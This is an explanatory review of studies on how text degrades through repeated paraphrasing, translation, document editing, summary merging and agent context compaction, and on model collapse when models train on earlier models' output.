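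Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, Qwen still used the same two sentences, but Llama 3.1 8B kept adding to its version. After 50 rounds, the original five words had become a 36-word sentence about background information, a solid foundation and events that unfold logically.

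The researchers then extended the sampled chains of GPT-4o-mini to 500 rounds:

| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentences in the first 50 rounds, average | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Different sentences in all 500 rounds, average | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with a new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Chains with at most three different sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

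Most chains were still producing new sentences, so they had not entered an exact cycle. But new sentences became less common. For film scripts, the average was 24.1 new sentences in the first 50 rounds and 104.2 over all 500, or about 9 per 50 rounds after the first 50.

The chains also kept returning to earlier sentences. Geng and colleagues estimated from the first half of each chain that about ten or eleven sentences accounted for 62 to 74% of the versions. These estimates didn't predict the second half any better than counting how often each sentence had appeared in the first half. The researchers concluded that the chains had not reached a stable long-run pattern even after 500 rounds.

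### How both results can be true

Wang and colleagues also used sampling, at a similar temperature of 0.6, so temperature alone can't explain the difference. The selection method probably matters more. At each step they generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable. If a model's most probable paraphrase has a 30% chance of appearing in one attempt, its chance of appearing at least once in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Keeping the most probable of ten therefore comes close to greedy decoding, and has much the same effect as learners always choosing the most probable language. When Wang and colleagues picked one of the ten at random instead, the cycles weakened.

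Another difference is that Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if even one character had changed, while Wang and colleagues measured similarity. If a 20-word sentence has four places where the model picks at random among three near-synonyms, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible versions. Fifty rounds would produce about 37 different ones on average, more than the 24 to 31 that GPT-4o-mini actually produced. Yet two versions would differ in only 2.7 of the 20 words on average, a similarity of about 0.87. Exact counting would suggest that the text keeps changing substantially, although only four words ever vary.

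This picture fits the chains that return to familiar sentences better than it fits Llama's prologue, which grew steadily. A 50-round example can't show whether that growth would eventually level off. Longer inputs also leave more room for variation. When Geng and colleagues used whole paragraphs, GPT-4o-mini rarely repeated a paragraph exactly, but it often repeated individual sentences.

Computer programs make it easier to separate structure from wording. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter small programs 300 times in a row, at temperature 1.0 and without selecting the best or most probable version. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, with commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall". In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the alterations led back to a structure that had already appeared, so each of these chains produced at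 most about 21 new structures. Most of the remaining variety came from swapping details within the same structure, such as left for right.

The prompt asked the model to change the program, so an instruction to preserve meaning can't explain this repetition. The small programming language can't explain all of it either, because a conventional method that replaced random parts of the same starting programs didn't converge in a comparable way. The structure can settle even when the surface keeps changing, which is consistent with both paraphrasing studies.

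A different instruction can prevent settling altogether. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts a prompt to make a sentence slightly more natural with one to summarise a text and then negate its main idea. The first was meant to make the text settle and the second to keep its meaning changing. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) also reports that repeated paraphrasing may make meanings converge, while repeated negation may make them diverge. Whether a chain settles therefore depends on the combination of model, instruction and method of choosing words, and a result for one combination may not hold for another.

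## Repeated rewriting and summarising: what happens to the facts

A chain of rewrites can settle into stable wording after it has already lost or changed important facts. To measure this, researchers have to check each version against the original text, because comparing it with the previous version misses any error that both contain.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested repeated translation in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They used 150 English texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each translated every text into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged what share of the claims in the new English versions were supported by the original.

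In one chain, Llama translated a news item into Thai and back:

| Round | The story | What the 50,000 refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine after slabs fall off the lorry and write off a passing car | The value of the car, in pounds |
| 2 | A lorry driver gets a fine after one slab falls off and damages a passing car | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | A bus gets a fine after a rock falls off it and makes cars swerve | The fine, in dollars |
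| 50 | A bus gets compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |
| 100 | A small car gets compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion | The compensation, in dollars |

The number stayed in the text through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed. The first errors were small, such as one slab instead of a load of slabs. Later versions built on these errors until the text described the offender as the victim.

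Facts disappeared much faster through Thai than through French. On the news articles, the published rate of loss for Thai was about four and a half times the rate for French with Llama, and five times with Mistral. Thai was the worst of six languages for both models on all three collections, and French, German and Dutch were the best. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training, but did not test this. The rates are useful only for comparison. Mistral's rate for Thai, 0.038, can't be the average loss per round, because at that pace a score of 1 would reach zero after 27 rounds.

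Fewer claims stayed accurate when the text passed through more languages. In one test, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with a randomly chosen model for each step. The share of supported claims fell to 5.4% by round 10 and 4% by round 100, so nearly all the loss occurred in the first 10 rounds, or 50 translations.

A stricter prompt and a lower temperature both helped, at least on the 30 news articles used to test them. The prompt told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. With French and a temperature near zero, the score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The near-zero result suggests that a chain can stop losing facts early, although Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well translate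 more reliably.

### Hospital notes after five rephrasings

The translation score ignores omissions, so a version cut down to one true sentence would score 100%.

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, also measured what was lost when small models rephrased hospital notes five times in a row. After each round, the researchers trained one program to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and another to assign diagnosis codes from a list of about 8,000. Readmission predictions stayed about as accurate, but coding gradually got worse. The notes had lost details about what was wrong with a patient but still indicated roughly how ill the patient was. Both programs were trained on notes that had been rephrased as many times as the notes they were tested on, so an unfamiliar writing style can't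 explain the decline.

A separate check on a small sample found that a single rephrasing could remove a lot of detail:

| | Claims in the new note that the original supports | Facts from the original that survive | Surviving facts, notes over 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 59% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 81% | 72% |

When Llama rephrased long notes, 90% of its claims were supported, but only 31% of the facts survived. An audit that looked only for unsupported claims would miss the lost facts, which were the larger problem. Rephrasing the notes in pieces of about 150 words raised the share of surviving facts to 79%, but the share of supported claims fell to 87%, often because the model guessed at context that was in another piece.

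### Twenty edits to one document

Workplace documents also go through many edits that aren't supposed to change their content. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested such edits with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields from accounting to music notation. Each editing task has a second task that reverses it. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original, so the result can be compared with the original and nobody has to write a correct answer for each task.

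Software written for each field compares the result with the original. In a recipe, it treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same, but a change from 200 g to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Each model made ten round trips, or 20 edits, and started every edit in a new session with only the current files. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the 19 models:

| | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
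|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three models lost an average of 25 points, the basis for the paper's headline claim that frontier models corrupt a quarter of a document. Gemini, the best, lost 19. A short test would have been misleading, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

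Results also varied with the material and the setup. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code almost without loss, but Gemini reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4 finished with 91 points on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. Leaving out unrelated files raised its main score from 71.5 to 77.8, and giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the score to 68.3.

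These scores are from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Progress had been fast up to then, with GPT 5.4 scoring 57 points higher than GPT 4o, a model 16 months older. The scores may also slightly overstate the models' ability, because in about one step in six a model carried out only part of the instruction, and a partial edit is usually easier to reverse.

### Do failures strike evenly?

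Most of the damage came from a few large failures, although the averages look like slow erosion. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as critical if the score fell by at least 10 points in one round trip. Such failures accounted for 81% of the points GPT 5.4 lost, and a larger share for almost every other model.

Critical failures lowered GPT 5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points per run, but only 55% of its runs had one, so those runs must have lost about 48 points each to critical failures. Smaller errors took off about 6 points per run. After 20 edits, most documents were probably either mostly intact or badly damaged, with few scoring near the average of 71.5.

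If every round trip had the same independent chance p of a critical failure, the share of runs with at least one after n round trips would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of first round trips. At a constant rate, 78% of runs would have had one after ten. The last column below gives the chance of a critical failure in that round trip for runs that had not yet had one:

| Round trip | Expected share of runs with a failure | Observed share | Chance of a first failure |
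|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 23.5% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 36.2% | 30.1% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 64.9% | 48.2% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 77.6% | 55.2% | 3.9% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some documents are harder than others. The hard ones fail early, so easy documents make up a growing share of the runs that have not yet failed. Suppose 58% of runs have a 24% chance of failure in every round trip and the rest have none. Then 13.9% would fail in the first round trip, 43% by the fifth and 54% by the tenth, which is close to the observed figures. Other mixtures would fit too, but the large differences between fields and document lengths make a mixture of this kind very plausible.

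Repeated tasks probably contribute to the lower failure rate in later round trips. Each set of documents had only five to ten editing tasks, so some tasks were repeated from the sixth round trip onwards, and models lose less when they repeat a task. But the failure rate had already fallen by the third round trip, before any task had been repeated.

A third possible explanation is that a damaged document has less content left to lose. This helps explain why average scores fall more slowly over time, but it can't explain much of the gap in the table, because the last column covers only runs without a critical failure, and these still had most of their content.

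### Deletion and corruption

Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from altered content. For 38 fields, software counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after the edits. If a document keeps a share k of its items and scores s, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

deletion = 1 − k

corruption = k − s

A recipe that keeps eight of its ten ingredients and scores 0.6 has lost 0.2 to deletion and 0.2 to corruption. By this measure, deletion accounted for 70 to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22 to 27% for the two Claude models.

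Corruption accounts for a larger share of the stronger model's loss, but not for more points. GPT 4o lost 85 points in total, about 25 of them from corruption, while Claude 4.6 Opus lost 27, about 20 of them from corruption. These figures are rough because the breakdown covers only some of the fields, but they suggest that stronger models have largely stopped dropping content and have reduced corruption much less.

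The counting method also treats a replacement as corruption, because the number of ingredients stays the same if a model drops flour and invents sugar. When the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, deletion made up 28 to 43% of failures for every model, so the models differed much less. Altered content is still the harder problem for a reader, because a wrong quantity is harder to notice than a missing page.

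### Summaries of summaries

Summarising a long book can also take several rounds. In hierarchical merging, a model divides the book into chunks, summarises each chunk, then joins neighbouring summaries and summarises them again until one summary remains. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) used chunks of 8,000 tokens on novels averaging 133,000 tokens. If each summary has about 1,000 tokens, 17 chunk summaries merge into three and then into one, so the model has to keep a fact through three rounds of summarising for it to reach the final summary.

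Ou and Lapata's results give only mixed support to their claim that merging summaries can amplify hallucinations. They compared merging with summarising each book in one go, after cutting off any text beyond the model's limit. With Llama 3.1 8B, merged summaries of novels scored lower than direct ones on an automatic check against the source, at 55.8 against 60.7. With the 70B version, the two methods were level. Merged summaries scored higher with both models when the measure was based on claims shared with expert-written summaries.

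They also checked the claims in five summaries of one novel by hand:

| | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct summary | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging, with citations | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Merging, with passages from the book alongside the summaries | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging, with passages instead of the summaries | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

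Keeping passages from the book beside the summaries gave the best result. This makes sense, since the model can correct an earlier mistake only if it can still see the source. But the percentages are consistent with summaries of about 22 claims and, if so, this method beat ordinary merging by three claims.

Merging can produce a good summary. According to Ou and Lapata, *BooookScore* (Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of book-length summaries, used this method, as did Kim, Chang and colleagues' audit of summaries of novels, in which most of Claude 3 Opus's claims were faithful.

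### Agents that summarise their own history

AI agents that work for hours produce more text than a model can take in at once. The software then usually has the model replace its earlier history with a summary, a step called compaction. A long session may need several compactions, and each one after the first summarises the previous summary along with newer work.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested how well models recalled facts after one compaction. The facts were invented measurements of how strongly numbered drugs act on numbered targets. The table gives the share of about 20 questions that each model answered correctly from the summary. The second column gives a baseline, calculated from the compression ratio, for the share of facts that would survive if the model copied as many as would fit.

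| Compression | Copying | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 80% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 times | 20% | 45% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 times | 10% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 times | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

At 20 times compression, no method could have kept many of these facts, because random measurements contain no pattern that could be used to shorten them. At 2 times, three of the four models did far worse than copying half the list would have, probably because they wrote a general description when the test required exact values.

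Another of their results is hard to believe. Sonnet 4.5 reportedly answered 40% of questions correctly after compressing 2,000 facts into about 3,000 characters. If 40% of all the facts had survived, each would have had fewer than four characters on average, too few for a value such as "47.3". The 20 questions may have been unrepresentative, or the test may have been faulty.

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a general lower limit on such errors. Let H be the uncertainty about an answer in bits, I the information about it that the summary retains, and K the number of possible answers. A simplified version of their formula is:

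error rate ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂ K

If a measurement has 1,024 equally likely values, H and log₂ K are both 10. Anyone guessing the value from a summary that retains 4 bits about it will be wrong at least 50% of the time. A yes-or-no question needs only one bit, which may be why the rephrased hospital notes remained useful for predicting readmission.

For repeated compaction, Zahn and Chana placed 20 project rules in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. One was to retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. These are averages of five runs:

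| Compactions | Total compression | Rules recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% |

The second and third compactions each lost roughly 30% of the remaining rules. But total compression also rose with each round, so it isn't clear whether repetition itself did any harm. A single 31-fold compaction would have been a useful comparison. Independent tests would also be useful, because Zahn and Chana propose a rival system that stores facts in a database.

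Colaco and Lahjouji write that researchers almost never measure repeated compaction. They predict that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds if the agent can't recover what it discarded, and stay level if it can look up the original. Three rounds are too few to test the first prediction, and growth must eventually slow because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

### Do numbers and exceptions go first?

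Zahn and Chana say that compression first discards exact numbers, unusual cases and exceptions to general rules. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Every fact in the first test was a number and every rule in the second was an exception to normal practice, so there were no ordinary facts for comparison. They also say that forgotten rules revert to the usual default, such as three retries, but their table counts only whether a rule was correct, partly correct or lost, so it doesn't show what replaced the lost rules.

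Some measured evidence suggests that certain kinds of information are lost more than others. In the rephrased hospital notes, body spaces and medical devices were among the medical concepts most often missing, while the models tended to add more general terms. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, cite research on agents in which prohibitions faded faster than requirements. They also cite a finding that agents lose instructions about how to work, or what not to do, far more often than descriptions of what to build.

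Numbers may be a special case, since the figure of 50,000 in the lorry story lasted longer than the lorry, the driver and the slabs. A translator can copy digits without understanding them, whereas a summariser has to decide whether to include them. Numbers may therefore survive translation and disappear in summaries, but none of these studies compared the two.

### Convergence, drift and one-way loss

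A falling score doesn't show whether chains converge or drift at random, because both can move a text away from its source. A slowing decline doesn't distinguish them either, because a random walk's typical distance from its start also grows more slowly over time, by only about 5% between steps 90 and 100.

In the longest DELEGATE-52 runs, GPT 5.4 lost 20 points in the first ten edits, 7 in the next ten and 14 over the following 80. Laban and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in any of the four models they ran for 100 edits, but one of the other three fell only slightly near the end, from 50.6 points after 80 edits to 50.4 after 100.

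The chains that settle most clearly stay close to their source. When GPT 5.4 repeated one edit and its reversal ten times, its score was 94 after the first round trip and 87 after the tenth. With varied edits on the same documents, the score fell from 95 to 67. Translation through French at near-zero temperature also levelled off early. The text stayed fairly close to its source under both the repeated edit and the French translation, so different documents would not have ended up alike.

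A score near zero can fail to reflect further change. In the translations through several languages, almost none of the original claims were left after ten rounds, so the score could not fall much further. The text may still keep changing after that point, as in the lorry story, where the victim changed from a bus to a small car between rounds 50 and 100.

Omissions follow a different pattern, because later summaries rarely restore a dropped detail. Suppose each summary of the Mill Bridge report has a 20% chance of dropping the ban on lorries. After ten rounds, only 11% of chains would still mention it (0.8¹⁰). Reports with different restrictions would all tend towards unrestricted claims, and so converge in that respect even if their wording never settled. Single summaries of medical studies often broaden the conclusions in a similar way.

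### Do chains from one source reach the same false statement?

Most of these experiments can't show whether different chains made the same error, because they report only how much each chain lost. Woolford and Suzuki came closest, although they repeated a single compaction instead of running chains. They had the model summarise one session 35 separate times. In that session, a coding agent had found a way to clean up copied text by intercepting a program's copy function, but 26 of the summaries stated flatly that this approach was impossible. With another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, 16 of 20 summaries said there was no supported way to do it.

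Some agents then treated the false verdict as their own finding. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API". After these summaries, the first model continued with its original plan in 13 of 35 runs, and GPT-6.1 Terra in none of 20. Without compaction, the first model did so in all 15 runs. Woolford and Suzuki designed a method that keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and lets the agent look up its history. With this method, the first model continued with its plan in 24 of 35 runs. The summaries were only part of the reason agents abandoned their plans, since several agents using the first model continued despite a strongly negative summary.

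The result shows that independent summaries of one source can repeat the same falsehood, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The researchers chose the session because an earlier compaction of it had gone wrong. The agent had recorded its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summariser never saw. The summaries may therefore share the error because they were all written without that evidence, rather than because the models are prone to that particular error.

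A direct test could start with 50 documents containing known numbers, exceptions and prohibitions. Each document would go through 40 separate chains of ten summaries, with some randomness in word choice so that the chains would not be identical. Reviewers would record every false statement and group those with the same meaning. If 20 chains got the same fact wrong, there would be 190 pairs of chains to compare. The errors would match in roughly 10% of pairs if ten different errors were equally common, and in at least 60% if one error made up 80% of the total.

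The researchers would also need altered copies of each document. In the Mill Bridge report, the ban could apply to lorries in one copy, buses in another and caravans in a third. If most chains from all three ended with a bridge open to all traffic, that would be strong evidence of a shared endpoint. If the final texts mentioned many different vehicles, and chains from the same copy agreed no more often than chains from different copies, random drift would be the better explanation. A second set of chains with access to the original at every step would show how many of these errors the model could correct.

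## Training models on the output of earlier models

In the chains described so far, the same model changed the text at each step. Developers create a different loop when they train each new model on text that the previous model wrote. An error that a model learns in training can appear in anything it writes, whereas an error in a rewritten email affects only that email.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of "model collapse". In the early stage, the model loses rare content. In the late stage, its output hardly resembles the original data and often has little variety.

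### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the training data for the next generation. They repeated this for nine generations, in five runs.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, still well below 115, so later models had learned part of the task. The rise was small when every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, although these models made ten passes over their data instead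 of five.

Later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, and also some that it would almost never have written. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

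The researchers name three sources of error: a finite sample can miss rare content, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Their use of beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, probably added a fourth. Every generation trained on text that was more typical than the model's own probabilities implied, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from chance.

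### How chance alone makes a loop settle

A loop can settle even if the model has no preferences and training works perfectly. Take a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Draw M numbers from it, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw M numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit, the one that makes the drawn numbers most probable, uses their average x̄ as its mean and has the variance

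σ̂² = (1/M) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This is usually too small, because numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of Mσ². The variance of x̄ is σ²/M, so the last term has an expected value of σ². Subtracting and dividing by M gives

E[σ̂²] = σ² × (1 − 1/M)

The expected variance shrinks by this factor every round. With M = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰).

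The theorem by Shumailov and colleagues divides by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. The variance still shrinks towards zero in virtually every run, because the random changes multiply. A rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20%, for example, leaves 96%. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the typical run shrinks:

| After 100 rounds with M = 100 | Average variance left | Variance left in the median run |
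|---|---|---|
| Dividing by M | 37% | about 13% |
| Dividing by M − 1 | 100% | about 36% |

The mean also drifts randomly. With the maximum-likelihood fit, its expected squared distance from the starting point after t rounds is σ² × (1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵗ), or 63% of σ² after 100 rounds. Eventually each run produces a single number over and over, and the numbers from different runs vary as much as the original data did.

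Rare content disappears first because a random sample is more likely to miss it. If a fact appears in one in 1,000 passages on average, a random sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of missing it. For a fact in one in 100 passages, the chance is under 0.01%. A model that learns only from the sample can't recover the missing facts.

### Noise or a shared bias?

As with repeated rewriting, separate runs should end with different versions of a fact under noise alone and with the same version under a strong shared bias. Shumailov and colleagues show that under sampling noise alone, only one version eventually remains, and each version's chance of being the one left equals its original share. If 70% of the passages about a bridge give March as the month it closed and 30% give May, March would be the only month left in 70% of runs.

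A few runs from the same data aren't enough for this test. If each run has a 70% chance of ending with March, all five runs will end with March by chance about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Researchers therefore also need runs that start from different data.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) provide data for such a test, though on grammar and vocabulary rather than facts. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, using 50,000 generated passages in each. Every generation started from the same base model, so only the text carried changes forward. They ran each condition five times, with a different random seed each time.

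The runs grew more alike over the ten generations. A measure of the difference between them, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.042 to 0.019, whereas noise alone should have moved them apart. But the starting figure is puzzling, since runs that began with the same passages should have had a difference of zero. The models' active vocabulary also halved, from about 28,400 words to 14,200, which could make any two samples look more similar.

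The direction of change is better evidence of a bias. In LLaMA's English text, the share of regular verb forms, such as "wringed" for "wrung", rose from 62% to 87%, and all five runs ended between 85% and 89%. Noise would have made some verbs more regular and others less, leaving the average roughly unchanged. It would also have had little effect with so many passages. In the bell-curve example with M = 50,000, 99.98% of the expected variance remains after ten rounds.

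Some of this bias may come from the sampling settings. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, which favours common forms in every generation. The share of regular verbs reached 92% at a temperature of 0.5 but only 81% at 1.0.

The researchers also varied the starting data, beginning one set of runs with ordinary text and another with artificial text that had perfectly regular grammar. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the runs that began with ordinary text and from 0.52 to 0.33 in those that began with artificial text. This is consistent with both sets converging on the same score, but the score for ordinary text fell by 0.07 in the last three generations alone, so the runs may not have settled yet.

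### What filtering changed

In a further experiment, a larger model scored the generated passages on question answering, internal consistency and summarisation, and only the best 70% went into training. Guo and colleagues compared this with keeping everything and with keeping a random 70%:

| LLaMA-2, after ten generations | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of structure and meaning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
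| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the choice of passages rather than from having fewer of them. Selecting for quality is itself a bias, and here it opposed the drift towards simpler text. It is less clear whether the quality filter changed the endpoint or only delayed it, because the consistency score had already fallen from 0.51 in the fifth generation to 0.48 in the tenth. The filter also didn't check passages against a trusted source, so a clear and consistent falsehood could have passed.

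### When a random seed acts like a bias

Reusing the same random numbers in every generation can make chance look like a bias. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found this problem in loops that used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. If a user gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random draws. A word favoured by the draw at the tenth step, for example, then appears at that step in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the word more likely, and reusing the seed in the next generation favours it again.

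They tested four ways of setting the seed on StableLM-2-1.6B. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique:

| Seed | Before training | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all prompts, reused every generation | 98% | 15% |
| Same for all prompts, new every generation | 98% | 96% |
| Different for each prompt, reused every generation | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Different for each prompt, new every generation | 99.9% | 99.9% |

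In the first row, a single phrase ended up in every sample. Two runs with the same seed could reach the same phrase even if the model had no initial preference for it, so the test for a shared bias needs independent random numbers. Guo and colleagues used five seeds, which should prevent this problem when comparing their runs.

Independent seeds didn't stop all change. Five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations, even though almost every four-word sequence was still unique. *SIGMA* (2026) reports a mild but steady narrowing over 50 generations, although every generation restarted from the same base model.

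### Facts fail before fluency

A model can lose facts while its answers still look normal. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations. They tested successive generations on 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

They describe three stages. At first the model keeps its knowledge. Then its accuracy falls, but it still follows the question format and often gives its wrong answers high probability. Finally, it stops following instructions and its accuracy is close to that of random guessing. The second stage came late with 25% generated text and early with 100%, and at 100% the model went on to the third stage.

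One question asked what two groups in ancient India had both opposed. The correct answer was "Brahminic orthodoxy". The table shows the model's answers and the probability it gave them:

| Generation | 25% generated text | 50% generated text | 100% generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong (77%) | Wrong (77%) | Wrong (77%) |
| 2 | Correct (97%) | Correct (95%) | Wrong (81%) |
| 6 | Correct (99%) | Wrong (90%) | Off the subject (9%) |
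| 11 | Wrong (86%) | Wrong (98%) | Gibberish (0.1%) |

In the middle column, the model was more confident in its wrong answer at generation 11 than in its correct answer at generation 2. A user couldn't have detected the error from the format or the model's confidence. But the original model also got this question wrong, so the example illustrates the stages better than it shows a loss of knowledge. The fall in accuracy across the full set of questions is the evidence for that loss.

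The timing also depended on the prompt. On US history questions with 50% generated text, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about generation 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a lost ability to use a particular format.

Keisha and colleagues report that accuracy on questions about world religions fell 15 times more slowly when they trained models on text about that subject instead of general text. At their reported rates, the loss over 14 generations would be 0.8 percentage points instead of 12. On a test of 100 questions, 0.8 points is less than one question, so the ratio of 15 is very imprecise even if the benefit is real. The test also didn't measure changes in the models' knowledge of other subjects.

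These results don't show whether separate loops would learn the same false answers. At generation 11, the model trained on 25% generated text chose "Bhakti devotionals" and the one trained on 50% chose "Legalistic asceticism", but that is only one question under two conditions. Running each condition several times with different random seeds would be a better test.

### Keeping the original data

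Many collapse experiments discard the original data after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet usually joins older text instead of replacing it. They compared the two cases mathematically with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. If each generation adds T examples with noise variance σ², the expected error after n generations is:

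replacing the data: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

keeping all data: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each generation's data are added to the earlier data, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first generation's. Over any number of generations, these contributions total less than π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first, so the squared error is never more than about 64% higher than after training once on real data.

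They also considered a training set that grows at the same rate but contains only text from the latest model. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's:

| Generations | Replace the data | Larger set, all generated | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found similar results with small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) trained on simple children's stories. Prediction error on stories like the originals rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to the old ones. Using larger sets of purely generated stories only slowed the rise in error, so the benefit of keeping the old stories doesn't come just from having more data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tests the value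 of keeping the first dataset rather than of human writing in particular.

Accumulation also stops the bell curve from collapsing. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that the expected variance then levels off at

σ² × sin(π/√M) / (π/√M)

With M = 100, this is about 98% of the original variance, however many rounds follow. They also tested a compromise in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. Its error was higher than when each model trained on all the accumulated data, but it usually levelled off, whereas the error kept growing when each round's data replaced the previous data.

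Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast between replacing data and accumulating it when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 models. But Liu and Han found that the study's code reused seeds across a batch. In the data released for one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. This repetition could have affected how quickly the models deteriorated, but Liu and Han did not measure by how much.

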